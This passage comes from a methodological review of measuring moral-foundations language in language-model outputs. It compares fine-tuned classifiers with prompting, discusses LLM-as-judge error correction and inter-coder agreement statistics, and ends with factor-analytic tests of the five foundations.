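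Results varied more on other kinds of text. On the Moral Foundations Vignettes, Mformer's AUC was 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty, partly because it classified some disloyal acts, such as a head cheerleader booing her school's team, as disobedience. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of short moral rules based on chatbot replies, AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.75.

MoralBERT fine-tunes BERT and labels the virtue and vice poles separately. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) list annotated tweets as its training data and report that it ranked texts less well than Mformer on eight of nine collections and equally well on the ninth. Nguyen and colleagues had decided against separate labels because annotators' judgments of virtue and vice add noise and cultures differ over which traits are virtues.

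Both classifiers return scores between 0 and 1, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off. In a study of Reddit judgments, Nguyen and colleagues assigned each foundation to the 20 percent of texts that scored highest on it. This rule works for comparing texts within one collection. But if a researcher applied it separately to the answers of two language models, every foundation would appear in 20 percent of each model's answers, no matter how much the models differed. Comparing models requires one fixed cut-off score for all of them.

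### Prompting for all categories at once

Prompting needs no training data. The researcher gives a general-purpose language model a list of categories and asks which apply to the text. Earlier studies asked about one foundation at a time. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that asking about all of them in a single prompt works better. Their prompt describes the text as related to morality, names the five foundations with their vice poles, and tells the model to consider each in turn. The model enters a 1 or a 0 for each foundation in a fixed format.

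On Reddit comments, this prompt achieved an F1 of 0.43 for authority and 0.38 for sanctity, compared with 0.21 and 0.14 in earlier work. The earlier figures appear to come from a study that used a different model, GPT-4. When Chen and colleagues put the separate questions to GPT-4o-mini, which they also used for their own prompt, the scores were 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity. Changing the prompt therefore helped more with authority, and less with sanctity, than the published comparison suggests. The authority score of 0.17 is slightly worse than chance. About 19 percent of the comments involve authority, so labeling a random 19 percent of them would give an F1 of about 0.19.

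To explain the improvement, the team borrowed the idea of a classifier chain. In a chain, each classifier sees the text and also the labels that earlier classifiers have assigned:

ŷ_k = h_k(x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_(k−1))

Here x is the text, h_k is the classifier for category k, and ŷ_k is the label it assigns. Chen and colleagues went back to asking one question per foundation, but included in each question the labels that their joint prompt had given for the other four. F1 rose for every foundation.

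| Foundation | One question each | With the other four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

They conclude that the model benefits from information about which foundations tend to occur together. This is plausible, but the foundations are only weakly associated in the labelled data. The strongest correlation, between sanctity and loyalty, is 0.24, so either label accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The list of alternatives may matter more, because putting "authority" next to "fairness" and "loyalty" makes it clearer what the researcher means by authority. Different wording in the two prompts also complicates the comparison. The single question is whether a text "expresses" a foundation, while the joint prompt uses "involves", which is a looser standard.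 The chain experiment does not fully remove this difference, since the labels it supplies come from the joint prompt.

Joint coding can distort the correlations among labels. If the coding model uses one label to decide on another, those correlations partly reflect its learned associations between the labels. A researcher who wants to know whether care and fairness go together in a model's answers should therefore be wary of using labels from a joint prompt.

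Adding definitions, worked examples or word lists to the prompt did not significantly improve results on MFT, and asking the model to reason before labeling made them significantly worse. Rewording the prompt or reordering the foundations changed the AUC by at most 0.02.

A prompted model can also supply a graded score. GPT-4o-mini returns the probability of each possible next token, so a researcher can compare the probability of "1" with that of "0". In an example from Chen and colleagues, the probabilities of "1" and "0" for sanctity are about 0.70 and 0.30, and the score is 0.70. DeepSeek's service did not provide these probabilities when the team ran its tests, so they had only yes-or-no labels from DeepSeek-V3.

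Because the categories are just words in a prompt, the method carries over easily to other schemes. Chen and colleagues tested four frameworks:

- **MFT.** On short moral rules and the vignettes, the prompt had higher AUCs than Mformer for all five foundations. On longer debate arguments, Mformer was slightly ahead for loyalty and sanctity. The prompt also handled liberty, for which Mformer has no classifier, and made only one error in identifying it among the vignettes.
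- **Schwartz's values.** On American arguments the prompt's F1 was 0.44, higher than that of a BERT model trained on such arguments. On arguments from China, India and Africa, the same prompt did best with DeepSeek-V3.
- **Common Morality.** This is the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten rules, such as "do not deceive". F1 ranged from 0.41 to 0.95, depending on the rule and on how ambiguous the dilemma was.
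- **Morality-as-cooperation.** On 2,436 ethnographic paragraphs, a version with definitions had the best F1 for four of the seven types of cooperation, the plain prompt for two and a word-count model for one. Only seven of the paragraphs involve fairness, so the result for that category means little.

### Adding cooperation scores to a fine-tuned model

Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM system combines fine-tuning with a second moral theory, MAC. It starts from LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model much larger than RoBERTa. The first training stage uses 30 percent of Mformer's training data and 3,245 tweets in four languages. The second stage uses only the tweets, for which annotators also marked hate speech and the words that justified each label. For every text, CHARM also receives seven numbers derived from a word list rather than from human coders, one for each type of cooperation in MAC.

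The table gives AUCs averaged over the five foundations. Mformer was trained on text from the first three sources, and the last four were new to all the systems.

| Text | CHARM | MoVa prompt | Mformer | MoralBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| News sentences | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
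| Everyday social rules | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rules based on chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Vignettes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

CHARM clearly outperforms the prompt on familiar sources. On new sources the two score nearly the same, except on the vignettes, where the prompt does much better. The paper's headline claims give the largest gain on familiar text as 15.3 percent in one place and 29.5 percent in another, so the table is a safer guide.

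To see what the cooperation scores contribute, Fu and Rizoiu removed them and tested the system again.

| Text | AUC with | AUC without | F1 with | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Vignettes | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Rules based on chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The scores clearly helped with arguments and vignettes, although those collections are small, with 320 arguments and 132 vignettes. On the two collections of rules, the system ranked texts slightly better without the scores, although Fu and Rizoiu describe a large loss there in the text of their paper. F1 on the rules still fell without the scores, which suggests that the cut-offs transferred less well. The choice of training text mattered far more than the scores. When Fu and Rizoiu left out the Reddit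 comments, the AUC on vignettes dropped from 0.89 to 0.53.

CHARM is a poor choice for comparing MFT and MAC codings of a language model's outputs. Its MFT labels depend on MAC scores, so some of the agreement between the two schemes would come from how the labels were made.

### Why two studies disagree about prompting

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) conclude, contrary to Chen and colleagues, that prompting cannot replace fine-tuning. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer BERT-type model, and compared it with five prompted models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the annotated tweets and Reddit comments used to train Mformer. Given a simple prompt, the OpenAI and Anthropic models missed between 54 and 90 percent of the loyalty and sanctity cases.

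Most of the conflict disappears once we distinguish between text that resembles a classifier's training data and text that doesn't. Skórski and Landowska also trained a classifier on one source and tested it on the other. The table shows F1 averaged over the five foundations, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the prompted model.

| Method | Tweets | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same source | 0.74 | 0.58 |
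| Fine-tuned on the other source | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning has a large advantage over prompting only when the training and test texts come from the same source. Chen and colleagues also found this advantage when the fine-tuned model Mformer beat their prompt on tweets, news and Reddit comments, the kinds of text it was trained on. Their claim that prompting does better applies to new kinds of text.

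Cut-offs explain another part of the gap. Researchers can choose a suitable cut-off for a fine-tuned classifier's scores, but Skórski and Landowska recorded only a yes or no from the prompted models. With their simple prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected only 10 percent of the sanctity cases on Reddit. With the MoVa prompt, the same model had an AUC of 0.82 for sanctity there. A model can rank comments well and still label too few of them positive. When Fu and Rizoiu tuned the cut-offs for every system in the same way, the MoVa prompt reached an average F1 of 0.48 on Reddit comments, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini with Skórski and Landowska's simple prompt. The better prompt and cut-off narrowed the gap on this familiar text, but Mformer still did better, at 0.66.

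The published error rates for the fine-tuned classifier also need careful reading. The share of authority cases it missed on Reddit works out to 14 percent from one column and 36 percent from another, so the two columns probably use different cut-offs.

The rule for combining annotators matters at least as much. *The Moral Gap* counts a foundation as present if any annotator marked it, so if one of three people sees loyalty in a comment and the model does not, the model is scored as wrong. Bulla and colleagues (2025) used a strict majority rule instead, which kept mainly the clearer cases, and found that language models did better than human annotators. In a second paper, *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), Skorski and Landowska criticized the majority rule and instead used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and, from that, the most probable label for each text.

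Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54 percent of loyalty cases and 70 percent of sanctity cases on Reddit under the any-annotator rule, but 9 and 8 percent under the new method. Across all models and collections, the language models missed 19.4 percent of cases and the average human annotator missed 52.7 percent, though the models had a higher false-alarm rate (16.1 percent against 10.1). The method may favour the models somewhat, because Skorski and Landowska entered each one as an additional annotator, so its labels helped to determine the estimates against which they scored it.

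These classifiers were trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences written by people, so their results on new text are the relevant ones for model outputs. *MoVa* reports the closest tests. One collection is built on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models, each labelled as supporting a moral foundation, opposing it or being unrelated to it. The MoVa prompt was right 91 percent of the time on edited versions of these paragraphs, more often than two models fine-tuned on the originals. Another collection contains language models' answers to provocative questions, labelled with Schwartz's values. The fine-tuned models did better on the kind of answers they had been trained on, but prompting did better on answers to a new set of questions, where it was 87 percent accurate.

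Prompting is therefore a reasonable default for coding model outputs. A researcher who can label a large sample of the outputs might do better with fine-tuning, since the classifier would then be trained on the same kind of text it has to score. Fu and Rizoiu set CHARM's maximum input at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a long piece of advice has to be split before CHARM can score it. All the prompted models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher.

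### When one model codes another

A coding model's errors do not simply average out. Suppose a foundation truly applies to a share p of the answers. The share that gets the label is then

labelled share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 93 percent of the tweets that contained care and 92 percent of those that contained sanctity, but its false-alarm rate was 36 percent for care and 12 percent for sanctity. If each foundation applied to 10 percent of a model's answers and these error rates held, Claude Sonnet 4 would report care in about 42 percent of the answers and sanctity in about 20 percent. A researcher would conclude that the model emphasizes care more than sanctity, although the difference comes entirely from Claude Sonnet 4's coding errors.

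The problem may be worse when the coder resembles the model under study. Language models learn from overlapping text, and developers train them toward similar styles of answer. If both models tend to treat disputes as questions of harm, the coder will code ambiguous passages as care, and so will a second coder of the same kind. Agreement between two language models is therefore weaker evidence that the coding is correct than agreement between a model and a person.

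Indirect evidence suggests that models do differ from people in this way. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge 500 short moral cases and give their reasons. The models often reached the same verdict as the human majority, but even when they did, their reasons gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert. The study covers models' own judgments, not their coding of other texts. But a model that agrees with people about right and wrong could still differ from them about which considerations a text contains, which is what the labels record.

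A language model used as a coder may share biases with the models whose answers it codes. To test for this, a researcher can have people label a set of human-written and model-written answers, then check whether the coder makes more errors, or different ones, on the model-written answers. It also helps to use coders from several developers and to hide which model wrote each answer.

Missing labels can also introduce bias. In additional experiments by Skorski and Landowska, a content filter on OpenAI models rejected about 10 percent of the tweets for abusive or sexual language. Such texts are especially likely to involve harm or degradation, so dropping them would change the moral profile.

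### A prompt for the family-shop answer

The following outline adapts the joint prompt to a model's advice. Its rule is to code only stated reasons, as the first human coder did in the earlier example.

1. **Task.** Decide which of the five moral foundations the answer uses as a reason for what it recommends.
2. **Categories.** Care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation, with one sentence defining each.
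3. **Rules.** Assign as many foundations as apply, or none. Code only reasons stated in the answer. Do not count a person or a relationship merely because the answer mentions it.
4. **Text.** The user's question and the model's answer, each between clear markers, with a note that only the answer is to be coded and that any instructions in it are part of the text.
5. **Output.** First a 1 or 0 for each foundation, then the words that support each 1.

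The supporting words come last because asking for reasoning first lowered accuracy in *MoVa*. They allow a person to check each label quickly, although they do not show how the model arrived at it. For the advice to tell the father about the missing money, the expected output is:

| Foundation | Label | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | "is not humiliated" |
| Fairness | 1 | "unfair to the staff" |
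| Loyalty | 0 | |
| Authority | 0 | |
| Sanctity | 0 | |

Loyalty is the least certain of these labels, since the rules do not specify how to read the family's claim to the money. If the service reports token probabilities, the researcher can see how close the decision was and send close cases to a human coder.

With the original MoVa prompt, which asks only whether the text "involves" each foundation, the model would probably add loyalty and authority, matching the second human coder's labels. In one of Skorski and Landowska's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 marked authority in a comment that urged someone to report a stolen cat to the police. Bringing a theft to a father who runs the shop is a similar appeal to authority. Two studies could therefore use the same coding model on the same answers and report different amounts of binding language because one prompt asked for stated reasons and the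 other for any foundation involved.

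## Checking labels against human coders

An instrument's published error rates come mostly from tweets, Reddit comments and news, and the instrument may make different mistakes on a language model's advice. A researcher reporting how often a model appeals to sanctity therefore needs people to code some of that model's answers. The researcher can use their labels to check whether readers can agree on the category and to estimate the error rates needed to correct the instrument's percentages.

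### Drawing and coding the sample

Suppose an instrument assigns the sanctity label to 100 of one model's 1,000 answers. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about 20 with the label, too few to tell how often the label is right. It is better to stratify the sample by drawing a fixed number from each group, here 100 answers with the label and 100 without. The researcher does this for every model and category. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues used a similar approach in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* because moral language was too rare in tweets for random sampling. For each of seven topics, they took the 500 tweets with the highest scores from DDR, the seed-word method, in each of ten virtue and vice categories, and added 500 tweets with scores near zero.

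A stratified sample overrepresents sanctity answers by design, so the researcher has to weight the results. If human coders find sanctity in 55 of the 100 labelled answers and 4 of the 100 unlabelled ones, the instrument seems to have detected 55 of 59 cases, or 93 percent. But the 100 unlabelled answers stand for 900, so each of the four missed cases counts nine times. After weighting, the instrument detected 55 of about 91 cases, or 60 percent.

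Before coding starts, the researcher writes a codebook with a definition, examples and borderline rulings for each category. An entry for loyalty might look like this:

| Part | Entry for loyalty |
|---|---|
| Definition | The answer gives a duty to one's group, or to a fellow member, as a reason |
| Counts | "Your family has to be able to rely on you" |
| Does not count | "The money belongs to the whole family" (a claim of ownership, so code fairness) |
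| Borderline | The answer raises loyalty only to overrule it: code "relevant", not "endorsed" |

The third row settles the disagreement over loyalty in the family-shop answer by setting a convention, and another researcher could reasonably choose the opposite one. Readers therefore need the codebook to interpret the percentages.

At least two people then code every sampled answer independently. They should not know which model wrote an answer, because a coder who expects that model to be preachy may find more moral reasons in it. They should not see the instrument's label either, since it could sway them. It also helps if coders highlight the words behind each label, as coders did with hate-speech tweets for *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025). When two coders disagree, the highlights show whether they noticed different passages or read the same passage differently.

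A pilot round on a few dozen answers usually exposes gaps in the codebook. After the researcher revises it, the main round should use fresh answers. The agreement figures should come from the labels coders assigned before discussing them.

### Cohen's kappa and rare categories

Two coders will agree on many answers by luck, especially if both rarely assign a category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

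κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the category at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two coders label 200 answers for care and sanctity.

| | Care | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders assign it | 94 | 4 |
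| Only the first coder does | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second coder does | 6 | 6 |
| Neither does | 94 | 184 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| **Kappa** | **0.88** | **0.37** |

Each coder assigns sanctity to 10 of the 200 answers, or 5 percent. By chance, they would both assign it to 0.05 × 0.05 of the answers and both withhold it from 0.95 × 0.95, for an expected agreement of 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. The coders disagree on 12 answers in both columns, but for sanctity only 16 answers were marked by at least one coder, and both coders marked only four of those.

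Some researchers prefer the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets chance agreement at one half whatever the base rate. With two labels this gives 2 × p_o − 1, or 0.88 for both columns. PABAK is steadier than kappa, but it can make a category look reliable because coders rarely use it. The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts along with either statistic.

### Agreement on tweets, Reddit comments and news

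In the Twitter corpus, at least three trained students coded each of 35,108 tweets. Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two coders. Their published column for the whole corpus repeats the figures for tweets about Hurricane Sandy, so the table here gives the lowest and highest values across the seven topics.

| Foundation | Kappa, virtue pole | Kappa, vice pole |
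|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.10 to 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 to 0.64 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Authority | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.53 |
| Sanctity | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.28 |

Rarity explains only some of the low values. In the hate-speech set, a majority of coders gave the label "purity" to only 6 of 4,961 tweets, and kappa was 0.10 while PABAK was 0.98. But the vice pole of sanctity applied to 14 percent of the Hurricane Sandy tweets and 19 percent of the #MeToo tweets, and kappa was still only 0.19 and 0.28. Authority applied to just 5 percent of the Black Lives Matter tweets, yet its kappa was 0.54. Coders seem to find sanctity hard to recognise even where it is fairly common. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) also reports lower agreement for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness in this corpus, using Krippendorff's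 alpha, a statistic that allows for coders who labelled different texts.

Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK for three corpora, after merging the virtue and vice poles.

| Corpus | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News passages | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | not meaningful |

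PABAK rises when a category is rare, so the high values for loyalty and sanctity on Reddit are not evidence that coders recognised them easily. Two coders agreed only about two thirds of the time on whether a text contained any foundation. *EMONA* (2024), a study of news articles, similarly found that annotators had more trouble deciding whether an event carried a moral judgment than choosing among ten moral categories.

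The news figures, from the annotations behind the eMFD, are hard to compare with the others. Each annotator looked for only one foundation, so if one person highlighted a passage for care and another for fairness, they may be recorded as disagreeing, although neither rejected the other's label. Passages also average only about 1.3 annotations each, so the agreement figures depend on the minority that several people marked. Nguyen and colleagues give no agreement rate for this corpus because the sentences are extracts from longer articles.

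It is unclear how much training helps coders agree. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* reports six studies in which traditional coding produced low agreement and more detailed training barely changed it. Agreement was higher on a simpler task that asked for quick, intuitive reactions. But in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people judged whether 150 texts were moralizing, and the three with more than a year on the project agreed with each other most. Both results make sense if long practice with a scheme matters more than detailed instructions, though the three may also have agreed because they picked up the same habits while working together.

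Discussion can raise agreement between coders quickly. The two Portuguese coders in *MFTCXplain* reached kappas above 0.60 in every category only after a round of discussion, which Trager and colleagues say cleared up misunderstandings of the task. But Hoover and colleagues warn that too much pressure to agree suppresses real variation in how people read moral language, and they told their coders not to adopt shortcuts just to match one another.

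### Noise, or readers who differ

Whether to treat disagreement as error depends on its cause. A tired coder who misses a sentence adds noise, but a religious coder and a secular one may both read a sentence carefully and still disagree about whether it appeals to sanctity. Hoover and colleagues collected data on 13 of their coders (later studies of the corpus report 23 coders). Ten leaned liberal and two conservative, and on the MFQ's scale from 0 to 5 the coders averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. A more conservative group might well have labeled the corpus differently.

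Researchers can have coders label some of the same answers again after a few weeks. If the coders contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends this check, but it also cites a finding that coders become less consistent with themselves over time.

Another approach is to predict each coder's labels separately. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, gave every coder a learned vector and added it to the vector of the text:

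g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a)

Here e(x) represents the text, f(a) represents the coder, and a classifier uses their sum to predict that coder's label. If disagreement were pure noise, knowing who the coder was would not help. F1 for individual labels was 0.70 for offensive language and 0.71 for toxicity, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for a model given only the majority label. For irony, the gain of about 0.01 was no larger than the variation between runs. Some of the disagreement was therefore stable, though the study did not cover moral foundations. A stable difference may only mean that one coder needs more evidence before saying yes. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which labels the morals of stories with Schwartz's values, attributes much of the disagreement to such differences in threshold, especially on borderline texts.

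Skorski and Landowska took a third route, estimating the most probable label for each text together with each coder's error rates. Their model is a variant of one by Dawid and Skene:

Pr(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …

π_k is the share of texts whose true label is k, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that coder j answers y_j when the true label is k. For an invented example, suppose that sanctity applies to 10 percent of comments, and that each of three coders finds 45 percent of the true cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. These rates are close to the averages that Skorski and Landowska estimate for human coders on Reddit.

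| Labels | Any-coder rule | Majority rule | Estimated probability of sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes, two no | present | absent | 25% |
| One yes from a coder with a 1% false-alarm rate, two no | present | absent | 63% |
| Two yes, one no | present | present | 84% |

The method therefore takes into account which coders said yes. The program estimates each coder's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without needing them in advance, so a coder who often agrees with the others is estimated to be reliable.

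By this measure, the language models usually ranked among the top quarter of coders. But the method assumes that each text has one true label and that coders err independently. If most coders tend to overlook sanctity, the one who notices it will look unreliable. The method represents disagreement only as uncertainty about a single right answer, although Skorski and Landowska say it captures inherent human disagreement.

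They also had an independent expert review posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than the human coders, and the expert mostly sided with the AI. This check could reveal only what the human coders had missed, not what the AI had missed. One of their examples, a Reddit comment that calls a therapist's breach of confidence immoral and disrespectful, is also debatable. No human coder assigned it a foundation, while Claude Sonnet 4 assigned all five, including sanctity on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. The Reddit coders had a separate label, "thin morality", for moral judgments that invoke no particular foundation, and Skórski and Landowska counted that label as no foundation in their earlier paper. The human coders may therefore have recognized the moral judgment and labeled it "thin morality".

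Hoover and colleagues' majority rule counts a label if at least half of the coders assign it, so a tie is enough. Most of the election tweets had four coders, which makes ties possible. Among the labels that passed with an even number of coders, 61 percent were ties. A researcher comparing models should keep every coder's labels and check whether the models' ranking changes under the any-coder rule.

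### Correcting the shares

Once the researcher has chosen reference labels, two error rates are enough to correct an observed percentage. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of true cases that the instrument finds. Specificity is the share of answers without the category that the instrument leaves unlabelled, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Solving the previous section's formula for the labelled share, here called the observed share, gives

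true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when one language model grades another. In the following invented example, an instrument applies the sanctity label to more of model A's answers than of model B's.

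| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 10% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Calculation | 0.05 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.58 |
| **Corrected share** | **9.1%** | **10.3%** |

Counting only the correct labels reverses the order of the two models. In 1,000 answers from model A, the instrument labels about 100, of which about 55 are correct. In 1,000 answers from model B, it labels about 80, of which about 62 are correct. The higher error rate for model A could arise if that model often calls jobs and friendships "toxic" and the instrument wrongly counts the word as a concern about contamination.

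The correction works here only because it uses separate error rates for each model. If the researcher pooled the human-coded answers and used the average specificity of 0.965 for both models, the corrected shares would be 11.5 and 8.0 percent. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would grow from 2 points to 3.5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed this kind of failure in real data, where language models graded two other models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. Sharing error rates between models could produce a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

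The formula also assumes the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that coders agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Switching from a majority rule to an any-coder rule changes the sensitivity, the specificity and the "true" share.

### How many answers people need to code

The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. Dividing by 0.55, the value for model A, nearly doubles any error in the numerator, and dividing by 0.10 multiplies the error by ten. The corrected share can also be negative. If the instrument labelled 4 percent of model A's answers as sanctity and had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the corrected share would be −1.8 percent. This would mean only that the data are compatible with no sanctity in the answers.

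Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In this formula, p is the observed share among n machine-labelled answers, θ is the corrected share, q₀ is specificity and q₁ is sensitivity. Human coders judged the category absent from m₀ answers and present in m₁. With 1,000 machine-labelled answers and 100 human-coded answers of each kind per model, the 95 percent margins are about ±8 points for model A and ±5 for model B. The corrected difference of 1.3 points has a margin of almost ±10, so this sample could not show which model appeals to sanctity more.

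Nearly four fifths of model A's variance comes from the specificity term. When a category is rare, even a small false-alarm rate affects many answers, so it helps to have people code more of the answers that lack the category. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with ten answers that have the category and ten that lack it to decide how to divide the rest. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled items bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. That number is a poor general guide, because the corrected share in that example is exactly zero and they cut off the part of the interval below zero.

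Stratifying by the instrument's label gives a more precise estimate for the same coding effort. Coders in the earlier example found sanctity in 55 percent of model A's labelled answers and 4 percent of its unlabelled ones, so its share is 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.091, and the calculation doesn't divide by a small number. With 200 coded answers per model, the margin for model A falls to about ±4 points and the margin for the difference to between 5 and 6. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that newer estimators were more precise than Rogan and Gladen's. The older formula is still useful when the human-coded answers come from a different batch with a different base rate, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both batches.

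Even with unlimited machine-labelled answers, people would have to code well over 3,000 answers per model, half with the label and half without, to distinguish a 1.3-point difference on sanctity from sampling error. With 200 coded answers per model, a researcher can detect a ten-point difference, but should report two models 1.3 points apart as indistinguishable on sanctity.

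## Whether the five foundations are sound categories

Good agreement between coders can't show that the five foundations are the right categories, because coders can also agree on a useless category. If two people sorted model answers by whether they mention an even number of relatives, their kappa would be close to 1, but the labels wouldn't measure values. Psychologists have tested the foundations mainly by analysing how people answer the MFQ, with mixed results.

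How much these results matter depends on how a researcher uses the labels. Coding text by topic requires only that readers can tell the categories apart. Inferring a model's values also requires that the labels for a foundation reflect a single tendency that shapes the model's other judgments. To compare people across cultures, or a model with people, a researcher also needs the same score to mean the same thing in each group.

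### Factors and invariance

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept that its makers say it captures. For the foundations, much of the evidence comes from factor analysis. If one underlying concern for purity lies behind all the purity items, people who score high on one of these items should tend to score high on the others. Factor analysis looks for such groups of items and treats each answer as

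answer = starting point + loading × factor + error

The factor is a person's level of the underlying concern. The loading is how strongly the item depends on that concern, and the starting point is the answer expected from someone whose factor is zero. Researchers can specify in advance which items belong to which factor and then check how well the model reproduces the real correlations between items. CFI and RMSEA are two common measures of fit. CFI is 1 for a perfect fit and should be above 0.95. RMSEA measures the remaining error and should be below 0.06.

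Measurement invariance means that this equation is the same in different groups. Researchers test it in steps, checking whether the same items belong to the same factors, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the starting points are equal. They can compare correlations between groups if the loadings are equal, but to compare averages they also need equal starting points. In an invented example, people in two countries have an average purity factor of 2, and the loading of an item is 1 in both. The starting point is 1 in country A and 2 in country B, perhaps because the translator chose a milder word for "disgusting". The average answer is then 3 in A and 4 in B, although people in both countries care equally about purity.

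### How well five factors fit people's answers

In 2011, Graham and colleagues tested the MFQ on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. Five factors fitted better than the alternatives, with a good RMSEA of 0.046 but a CFI of only 0.824. Zakharin and Bates (2021) reviewed later tests in *Remapping the foundations of morality* and found that five factors usually did better than fewer, but that no model of the MFQ reached the usual standard for CFI. The table shows some of the results they collected.

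| Sample | People | Items | Factors | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American online sample | 26,014 | All 30 | 5 | 0.82 |
| New Zealand national sample | 3,994 | All 30 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 27 countries | 8,055 | Short form, 20 | 5, with items reassigned | 0.85 |
| British online sample | 1,042 | All 30 | 5, plus 2 for the item types | 0.91 |
| Western countries | 4,971 | 15 relevance items | 5 | 0.94 |
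| Non-Western countries | 1,997 | 15 relevance items | 5 | 0.94 |

The results for the 27 countries come from Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, who divided the countries into three sets of nine. In every country of the first set, the five-factor model produced at least one correlation between factors above 1, which is impossible and usually means the model has too many factors for the data. When they let the items regroup, only 10 of the 20 items were tied most closely to their intended foundations. The regrouped model ran without errors in six of the next nine countries, but no version of it ran in more than three of the last nine.

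Iurino and Saucier also tested invariance in the six countries where the regrouped model had worked. CFI was 0.87 when only the grouping of items had to match across countries, 0.82 when the loadings also had to match, and 0.62 when the intercepts did too. These results do not support comparing the countries' average scores. The short form may have contributed to the poor fit, since it has only four items per foundation and everyone answered them in the same order. But two other questionnaires worked better in the same survey, so the sample alone does not explain the failure.

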